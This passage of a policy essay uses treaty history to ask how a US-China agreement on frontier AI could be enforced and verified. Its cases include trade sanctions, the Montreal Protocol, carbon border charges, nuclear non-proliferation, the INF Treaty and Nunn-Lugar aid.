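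A minimum-membership clause is more powerful when members can also deny outsiders something valuable. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) finds that such a clause, combined with a credible threat of trade sanctions, may sustain full cooperation.

Members can make joining the better choice by refusing to trade with outsiders. Suppose that in the five-country example, trade between any two countries is worth 1 to each of them. If there are two members and two other outsiders, a country loses two trading partners whether it joins or stays out, so joining still leaves it worse off by 1. If there are three members, it loses three partners by staying out and only one by joining. Joining therefore preserves 2 more in trade, which exceeds the 1 it otherwise loses by joining, so it joins. The last country then has an even stronger reason to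 join. A clause that brings the treaty into force at three members takes the group past the tipping point, and once all five have joined, no country loses any trade.

A trade ban of this kind is coercion, as defined earlier, only if it leaves the outsider worse off than with no treaty. A single outsider in the example loses trade worth 4 but enjoys pollution cuts worth 12, so it is still better off. A country that did not care about pollution would only lose the 4, so the ban would be coercive. Barrett (1999) makes a similar distinction in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, arguing that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in solving the problem. The same ban could therefore be an incentive for a government that fears advanced AI but coercion for one that thinks the danger is imaginary.

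### Why heavier penalties can cost members

Barrett argues that if a treaty can stop its members from leaving, it can also stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheater can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes everyone can see what each country does. If breaches are secret and inspectors make mistakes, honest members will sometimes be penalized too.

Suppose that membership is worth 4 to a country after subtracting the burden of complying, and that secret cheating would gain it another 5. Inspectors penalise a cheater half the time and an honest member one time in ten, so a penalty of size F takes an average of 0.5F from a cheater and 0.1F from an honest member. A member does better by complying than by cheating if the difference, 0.4F, is more than 5, so F must be above 12.5. But an honest country does better by joining than by staying outside only if 0.1F is less than 4, so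 F must be below 40. Any penalty between 12.5 and 40 meets both conditions, though with weaker inspections there may be no penalty that does.

| Value of membership | Chance a cheater is penalised | Chance an honest member is penalised | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 12.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 50 | 40 (no penalty works) |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 33.3 | 80 |
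| 8 | 20% | 10% | 50 | 80 |

In the second row, a penalty heavy enough to deter cheats would also keep honest countries from joining. Either halving the number of false accusations or doubling the value of membership solves this problem, but raising the penalty does not. Heavy penalties are also less credible, because they usually do more harm to the countries that impose them.

Suspending benefits avoids part of this problem, because a wrongly accused country usually ends up no worse off than if it had never joined. But suspension can't take more from a cheater than membership is worth. If the 4 is an annual benefit, a four-year suspension takes away at most 16, which is enough only in the first row of the table.

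### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combines a membership threshold, trade limits and payments. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the planet from ultraviolet light. These chemicals were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989.

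Members then stopped buying the chemicals from non-parties. Later they stopped selling to them and importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the treaty's rules. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as others joined, until the holdouts had little choice but to join. The treaty also allowed a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Barrett notes that the parties never imposed this ban or needed to.

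Outsiders had good reason to believe the threat of trade limits. Without these limits, production would have moved to non-parties and undone the members' cuts, so the members had their own reason to impose the limits.

Developing countries needed another reason to join. They had caused little of the damage, and the substitutes were expensive. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. The two groups hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett argues that the payments also made the trade limits fair.

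When a party falls short of its obligations under the treaty, another party can report it, or it can report itself. A committee of ten parties looks into the cause and recommends a response to the full membership. The members can start by offering assistance, and they can also issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending production. According to Barrett, the other parties threatened to restrict its trade, more by implication than openly, and the threat worked. But Russia also received foreign money to close its plants, which it did in 2000, so the threat alone doesn't explain the closures.

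Montreal was an easy case in one respect. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Negotiators had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving, but they did not have to persuade the largest producers to act against their own interests. An AI agreement would have the same advantage only if the leading governments thought racing alone was too dangerous.

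Air samples revealed the treaty's best-known breach. Governments had reported that CFC production for most uses had ended by 2010. In 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Research summarised in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* traced around 60 percent of the increase to eastern China and concluded that the gas probably came from new production that violated the treaty. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who said they were using CFC-11. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

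The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell. In 2021 Montzka's team estimated that global CFC-11 emissions were about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, down from 69,000 in 2018 and close to the level before the rise. Another team found a matching fall in eastern China. The timing suggests that exposure and domestic policing ended most of the illegal production. The other parties did not restrict China's trade.

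China evidently found membership worth keeping, but firms on its territory still cheated in secret. The rise in emissions was reported about six years after it began. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but an AI breakout might be over much sooner, and a hidden training run releases no gas for distant stations to measure. Even air samples can be ambiguous evidence. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another chemical the treaty restricts. But the treaty still allows factories to use it as a raw material, so the emissions alone don't prove a breach.

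### Climate clubs and Europe's carbon charge

Greenhouse gases come from almost everything an economy produces, so deep cuts cost far more than giving up CFCs did. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes a club of countries that share benefits they deny to non-members. Each member would put a minimum price on carbon emissions, for example $25 a tonne, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making each product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

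Nordhaus tested tariffs on non-members in a model of 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if it gains. Without a tariff, no region joined, whatever the carbon price. When he started the model with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no penalty for outsiders, that coalition collapsed every time. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to get every region to join. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, the cost of joining had risen much more steeply than the penalty for staying out, so most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Even a 10 percent tariff, the highest he tried, did not bring everyone in.

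In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other rich countries have joined at $25 a tonne and the United States is deciding whether to follow. It is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if there is a 4 percent tariff. Much of that $44.1 billion comes from the $36.7 billion a year it would gain in trade by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Those gains depend on the outsiders not retaliating with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus assumes they don't, and he wants trade law to forbid it. If they did retaliate, the tariff could hurt the members too, which is the weakness he introduced it to avoid.

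Every region in the model, including some that would stay outside, would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no club, because it would benefit from the members' emissions cuts. But across all the combinations of price and tariff tested, regions were worse off than with no club in about 12 percent of cases. The club would be coercive for the main losers, South Africa and a group of Eurasian countries, whose economies are carbon-intensive.

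The European Union has built a version of a club on its own. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism puts a charge on imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, based on the emissions from producing them. Fischer and Mehling (2026) explain in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* that importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government that prices carbon at home can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Importers have had to pay the charge only since 2026, but other governments have known since 2019 that it was coming.

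The evidence so far on charges based on carbon content is more encouraging than Nordhaus expected. He thought they would bring in few countries because they affect so few goods. Fischer and Mehling report that the number of carbon taxes and trading schemes outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019 to 57 by August 2025, though some of those would have appeared anyway. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026) provides a better test, comparing 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability by about 2 percent. The response came mainly from richer countries. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) reports that lower-income countries have barely reacted, probably because they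 lack the money and administrative capacity. The Montreal Protocol's fund met a similar need.

A new carbon price may also be too low to change much. A modelling study described in PIK's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) found four countries that would gain by matching a European price of $100 a tonne: Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their participation would increase the global emissions cut by 73 percent. China, the largest emitter, would join only if the price were below $20. The import charge appears to be a stronger incentive for middle-sized economies that depend on the European market than for a great power, and an AI agreement would need the great powers first.

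Other countries may also fight back. India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the charge as a unilateral measure, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). By October 2026, the United States was investigating it as a possible trade barrier, as Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reported. The EU's member states and parliament nonetheless provisionally agreed on 1 December to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

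### Civilian nuclear help in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, rewards members with access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also gain security from their neighbours' restraint. Outsiders share some of that security, but suppliers can refuse to sell them reactors.

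Nuclear suppliers have sometimes sold to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 1992 the group decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, which kept most of this trade for treaty members. In 2008 it made an exception for India. Critics objected that India was getting the trade benefits of membership without giving up its weapons.

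The Indian test also illustrates the main objection to the bargain: the reward can help a country build what it has promised to give up. Reactors produce plutonium, and civilian programmes train engineers who could later work on weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for the agency's own assistance with producing and handling nuclear fuel.

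Nicholas Miller, however, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes make weapons easier to build, but argues that they also attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea abandoned its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to withhold support for its civilian reactors.

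These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements to provide help, some of which never led to a power station, while Miller looks at energy programmes. A country that wants the option of a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. The kind of help probably matters most. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or plants for making bomb material. A supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel after a breach, but it can't take back knowledge. Similarly, an AI agreement that rewarded its members could cut off a violator's access to shared computing power, but the violator would keep any model it had copied.

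## What terms and checks will unequal rivals accept?

Members of an agreement can withdraw a benefit only after they discover a breach. Any country could prove its compliance by letting its rivals inspect wherever they liked, but governments almost never offer this, and they seldom agree to limit arms at all. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

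### Open enough to prove compliance, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the problem to inspection itself. In their model, one country may secretly try to build a weapon and another wants to prevent it. Each attempt costs the first country k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda), in which case everyone learns of the weapon. If the attempt fails, the second country still notices it with probability τ (tau), which is higher when inspections are more open. S is what the two countries together gain from a deal, compared with what they would have if it collapsed, and the inspecting country can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. G is what the first country would gain from having the weapon rather than suffering the punishment for cheating. With δ again as the discount factor, a deal can deter secret cheating if:

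δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side of the condition is the reward multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The transparency requirement is the lowest τ that satisfies the condition. It is higher for a country that can build the weapon quickly and for a weapon that would greatly change the balance of power.

If inspectors also learn enough about a country's weaknesses, the inspectors' government does better by attacking that country or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting upper limit on openness the security requirement. A deal that relies on inspections needs a level of openness that meets both.

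Suppose keeping a deal is worth 10 to each country. The inspected country would gain another 15 by cheating undetected, but would get nothing if the other side caught it. Inspections deter cheating only if they catch it at least 60 percent of the time. The inspecting country keeps the deal as long as it could gain no more than 10 by misusing what it learns. The figures below are invented to illustrate the conflict.

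| Inspectors' access | Chance of catching a cheater | Gain from misuse, few secrets nearby | Gain from misuse, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (satellites and spies only) | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Scheduled visits | 50% | 3 | 8 |
| Short-notice visits | 70% | 5 | 13 |
| Any place, any time | 95% | 8 | 20 |

Short-notice visits satisfy both countries if there are few secrets nearby. If there are many, the countries have no deal, because short-notice visits risk exposing too much and scheduled visits, though safe, are too weak a check.

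If inspections could reveal cheating and nothing else, the two countries in the model could always reach a deal, even over a weapon that one could build quickly and the other could counter only slowly. The slower country would detect a breach at once and respond no more slowly than it would without a deal, so the deal would leave it no worse off. The repeated game described earlier was less favorable to a deal when a breakout would probably win, because the game's payoffs were fixed. In this model, the inspecting country can raise its rival's reward until the rival prefers to comply. A fast AI breakout therefore need not rule out an agreement in theory, though the reward might have to be very large and the inspections very thorough.

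### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so spying alone could not reassure Washington. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams.

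Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct visits to the sites that mattered for Saddam's safety. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings provide good support for the claim about inspections. The claim that war would have been avoided is harder to test, since a government determined to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

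Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. France insisted on inspections, which the Allies had already carried out in defeated Germany. Britain refused because its military stocks had run dangerously low. If inspectors exposed what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

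The superpowers agreed to inspections after they found a less revealing way to carry them out. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade detection by satellites. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology.

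Starting in 1986, American negotiators designed narrower checks. Inspectors would have access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their military's secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than the country. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

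Coe and Vaynman chose these three cases, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But the arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe look for the features of a technology that create this problem. They consider two. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, because an inspector who examines a widely used technology will probably learn about much else. They assess both features for 24 weapons technologies, which yield 29 cases because some changed over time.

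| | Narrowly used | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

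Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 cases, moderate support in one and neither support nor contradiction in five. They call the bottom right corner of this table the dead zone. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. The pattern is clear, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves, and the dead zone contains only five cases.

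A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. The Americans wanted to inspect space-launch sites too, because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, and the two governments agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the greater difference between missiles and space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, countries can sometimes make a technology easier to check by changing how they build and deploy it.

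A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much.

### Chips, data centres and models

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so applying the theory to AI chips goes beyond their evidence. Doing so is still useful because chips, data centres and models pose different problems.

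Chips are small, and the same chip can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. Inspectors who count chips learn how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need so much space and electricity, but the same machines can train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations. Those tools might also show the inspector customers' data or the methods that give a laboratory its lead.

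Models are the hardest of the three to inspect. A model consists of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and an inspector can't tell from them whether the owner will use it for medicine or war.

An agreement could avoid some of these difficulties by not trying to separate military from civilian AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, while leaving current, safe applications available. Inspectors would then need to know how large a training run was, but not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have made cheating much easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They would then have had to give up cars and lorries. A limit on all large training runs has the same kind of drawback,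 since it also delays any benefits from the next models.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends turning an agreement's goals into specific claims that others can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that some of the available methods are more mature than others.

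Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors, outside evaluators and whistleblowers. They can test a model, interview staff and read internal records, so they may notice problems that nobody thought to measure. This is the most familiar of the three approaches, and Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as an employee is an example. It also exposes the most confidential information. A company that opens its records to evaluators from its own country would still have good reason to refuse a rival government's inspectors. The two sides could use a neutral body instead, but each would have to believe that the other had no spies in it, and the inspections in Iraq give them reason to doubt that.

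Proof-based methods aim to confirm a narrow claim without revealing the data behind it, much as the INF sensor did with missiles. A laboratory might prove that a training run stayed below a certain size. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by amodo, a group that builds such tools, describes checking claims without revealing weights, training data or customer data. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on Tsinghua University's website, Dong recommends keeping records that show which model ran and what it did, and that nobody can alter unnoticed.

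Some of this technology already works. Confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips include, seals off a computation inside a chip and can produce evidence of which program ran. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted an approach based on existing tools of this kind, which an article in Lawfare describes as ready to use at scale. The Oxford Martin researchers consider the technology usable today only on a limited scale and for computations that are not very sensitive. They think highly sensitive ones would need serious investment in data centre security. The two assessments are compatible if they concern different users. A company that cooperates with a friendly regulator is unlikely to attack its own chips, but a government attempting a breakout could take them apart.

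Infrastructure-based methods track the chips, buildings and equipment that AI needs. Satellite images and chip inventories can already show where computing power is and how much there is, but they reveal little about the models. Monitoring devices attached to chips could show more about how a laboratory is using them, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the proposed devices. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite an estimate that chips able to enforce flexible rules on their users may take several years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could check AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort, new hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

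The approaches depend on one another. A mathematical proof can establish what happened on the machines in a declared data centre, but finding an undeclared one takes chip records, satellites, spies or a whistleblower.

The US and China have begun their dialogue with a much less revealing step, proposing in September 2026 a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Each side would decide what to report, so the system would need no inspectors. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

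### Dividing the burden unequally

Even with perfect inspections, rivals would have to settle how much each may keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the first three navies was 5:5:3.

Japan had wanted a better ratio but accepted this one partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less threatening near Japan. The United States could also have outbuilt Japan by more than five to three in an unrestricted race. The ratio was therefore better for Japan than no agreement, although many Japanese officers found it humiliating. The treaty limited large warships for more than a decade, while the powers competed in other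 weapons. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

The INF Treaty did the reverse. Both sides had to end up with none of the banned missiles, so the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. The bargain was less lopsided than it looks, because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the banned Soviet missiles could reach America's allies but not most of the United States. Both sides had eliminated all of the banned missiles by 1991, although Russia later broke the treaty.

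An AI agreement could use either method. Different ceilings on computing power would let the leader stay ahead, so the follower would probably want something else in return, as Japan did. Equal ceilings would appeal to the follower, but the leader would have to shut down some of its chips or stop adding new ones. Neither would preserve the balance for as long as a limit on battleships did, because a laboratory with better techniques can do more with the same chips. Countries may also prefer to wait. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe observed that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States.

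### Can a leader make itself less frightening?

A follower may also fear what the leader will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They aren't certain this is possible, but a rival that expected it might attack first. Rivals would find an American promise of restraint hard to believe, because the penalties that restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it had that much power. The people who made the promise might also change their minds or lose office.

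A government can try to make its promise more believable by giving something up or risking a loss. A president who breaks a public promise damages the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. Spending a large sum to demonstrate goodwill would not help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same sum to hold off an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. Patell and Guest find escrow more promising. The leading country would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise, which gives even an aggressive government a reason to hold back. But the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination, and the idea has little precedent.

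The leader could also try to make abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes them refuse. Rivals would also need to inspect the models and be confident that no others existed, which raises the conflict between openness and security again. A more modest step is to write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. On its own, this would be weak evidence of restraint.

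Still, a rival doesn't have to be certain that it is safe. Suppose its leaders see a 30 percent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it against them. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent risk. If several modest measures cut the last figure to 20 percent, the risk falls to 3 percent, which may be low enough that attacking first looks like the greater danger. The measures may not have to be permanent, since the rival may expect to catch up.

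### Politics at home

Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes agreements more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat doesn't bother with a deal. A change of leaders or a domestic crisis in the rival country makes the government less sure, so it may risk a deal with strict monitoring. Countries that already cooperate informally respond to the same uncertainty by writing down their commitments and adding a light exchange of information.

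The INF negotiations fit the first pattern. In 1987 Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Each side had reason to doubt its old assumptions, though neither had come to trust the other.

Upheaval can help start a deal and later help end it. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 but rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal, which Donald Trump abandoned in 2018. Ratification offers limited protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A Chinese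 negotiator therefore has to consider what the next president will want, whichever form the agreement takes.

After the summit of May 2026, Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By November, both the dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents were moving forward, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

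In China, the more likely difficulty is that local officials will not fully enforce Beijing's orders. They are promoted for delivering growth and investment, and a successful AI laboratory brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China is a similar case. An AI laboratory might split a large training run into pieces too small to report, or buy chips on the grey market, while local officials delayed the inspectors. American laboratories could do the same, though they would have more to fear from courts and the press.

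Beijing eventually dealt with the polluters by sending inspection teams that bypassed local authorities. It also admits international inspectors to some of its civilian nuclear sites, where they work alongside Chinese agencies. Similar arrangements for AI could serve China's government, which has little reason to want a laboratory secretly breaking a national commitment. Other parties would still struggle to tell a laboratory's secret breach from one that Beijing had approved. They could give the government a short deadline to stop the training and admit inspectors, and judge it by its response.

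## What has cooperation on safety between rivals achieved?

Cooperative security means that rivals use agreed openness, restraint and practical help to reduce dangers neither side wants. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted terrorists to steal a warhead or a collision between warships to start a war, so each had a selfish reason to help the other prevent both. Arms limits differ because each party may gain by secretly exceeding them, so they need inspections.

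### From limits to practical help

In 1982 an international commission chaired by the Swedish politician Olof Palme argued that nuclear rivals could be secure only together, since neither could win a nuclear war. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner developed a related idea in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*. They wanted states to rely on arrangements that all had consented to, and to keep forces that were suited to defence and open enough for others to see that nobody was preparing an attack. Perry and Carter later became US secretaries of defence.

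Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* contrasts this approach with Schelling and Halperin's, which treats arms control mainly as a technical way to stabilize deterrence. She thinks arms control could do more by gradually building a sense of society among states, so that they depend less on threats. In the 1990s, many people who had campaigned for treaties came to prefer joint projects and voluntary exchanges of information, partly because treaties took years to negotiate and then faced a fight over ratification.

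Practical help gives a country money, equipment or knowledge for a job it is willing to do but can't afford or doesn't know how to do, whereas an arms limit forbids it something it may want. A country receiving help therefore has fewer obligations it might want to break, and the donor can often check the result directly, for example by inspecting a scrapped submarine. But the donor may end up paying for work the recipient would have done anyway, and each side may learn more about the other's weapons than the other would like.

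### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory and little money to guard them. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme, later named Cooperative Threat Reduction, mostly sent equipment and contractors instead of cash. It paid for secure railway wagons and containers for moving warheads, and for crews to blow up silos and cut up submarines. It also helped build a plant at Shchuchye, in western Siberia, that destroyed chemical weapons.

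Lugar's office kept a running score. By about 2013 it stood roughly as follows:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Long-range warheads deactivated | 7,600 |
| Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | more than 900 |
| Missile silos destroyed | 500 |
| Submarine-launched missiles destroyed | nearly 700 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Heavy bombers destroyed | 155 |

The first row counts deactivated warheads, meaning those removed from their missiles or bombers. Russia took warheads apart in its own plants, where Americans couldn't watch, so the score does not show how many it destroyed.

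The clearest success was outside Russia. Ukraine had inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads and Kazakhstan about 1,400, enough to make them the third and fourth largest nuclear powers. Belarus had 81 missiles. By the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. Ukraine had reasons besides American money to give up its weapons. It received reactor fuel and security assurances, which Russia later broke, and it would have struggled to maintain the weapons. But the programme made it much cheaper to give them up.

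The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on the aid over two decades, about a thousandth of the American defence budget. Critics still thought it was too much. In *The Nunn-Lugar Act* (Cato Institute, 1996), Rich Kelly argued that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons. Russia would certainly have retired some of the old missiles without help, since many were at the end of their lives and the START treaty required cuts. But in the 1990s it could barely pay its officers, and retired submarines were rusting at their piers with nuclear fuel on board. The aid almost certainly sped up the work, although nobody can say by how much.

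Access to Russian sites was a constant problem. American auditors had to confirm that Russia was using the equipment as agreed, while Russian security officials suspected them of spying. In 2001 congressional auditors reported that Russia had not agreed to let Americans into 104 of the 252 buildings where the United States wanted to improve the protection of nuclear material. At Mayak, in the Urals, the United States spent more than $300 million on a fortified store for plutonium from dismantled weapons. The building was ready in 2003, but Russia did not start filling it until 2006, and the two sides never agreed how Americans could confirm that the plutonium came from warheads without learning about the warheads' design.

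Another failure, unrelated to secrecy, occurred when the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to neutralise rocket fuel from scrapped missiles without a binding promise that Russia would deliver the fuel. In 2002 Russian officials disclosed that the fuel had gone to commercial space launches.

Congress also tried to use the aid as leverage by requiring the president to certify each year that Russia was committed to obeying its arms control agreements. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration would not certify this because it doubted Russia's honesty about chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled for months until Congress allowed a waiver. Safety aid is a poor benefit to withdraw after a breach, because if the United States punished Moscow by no longer guarding plutonium, it would also put itself at greater risk from nuclear theft.

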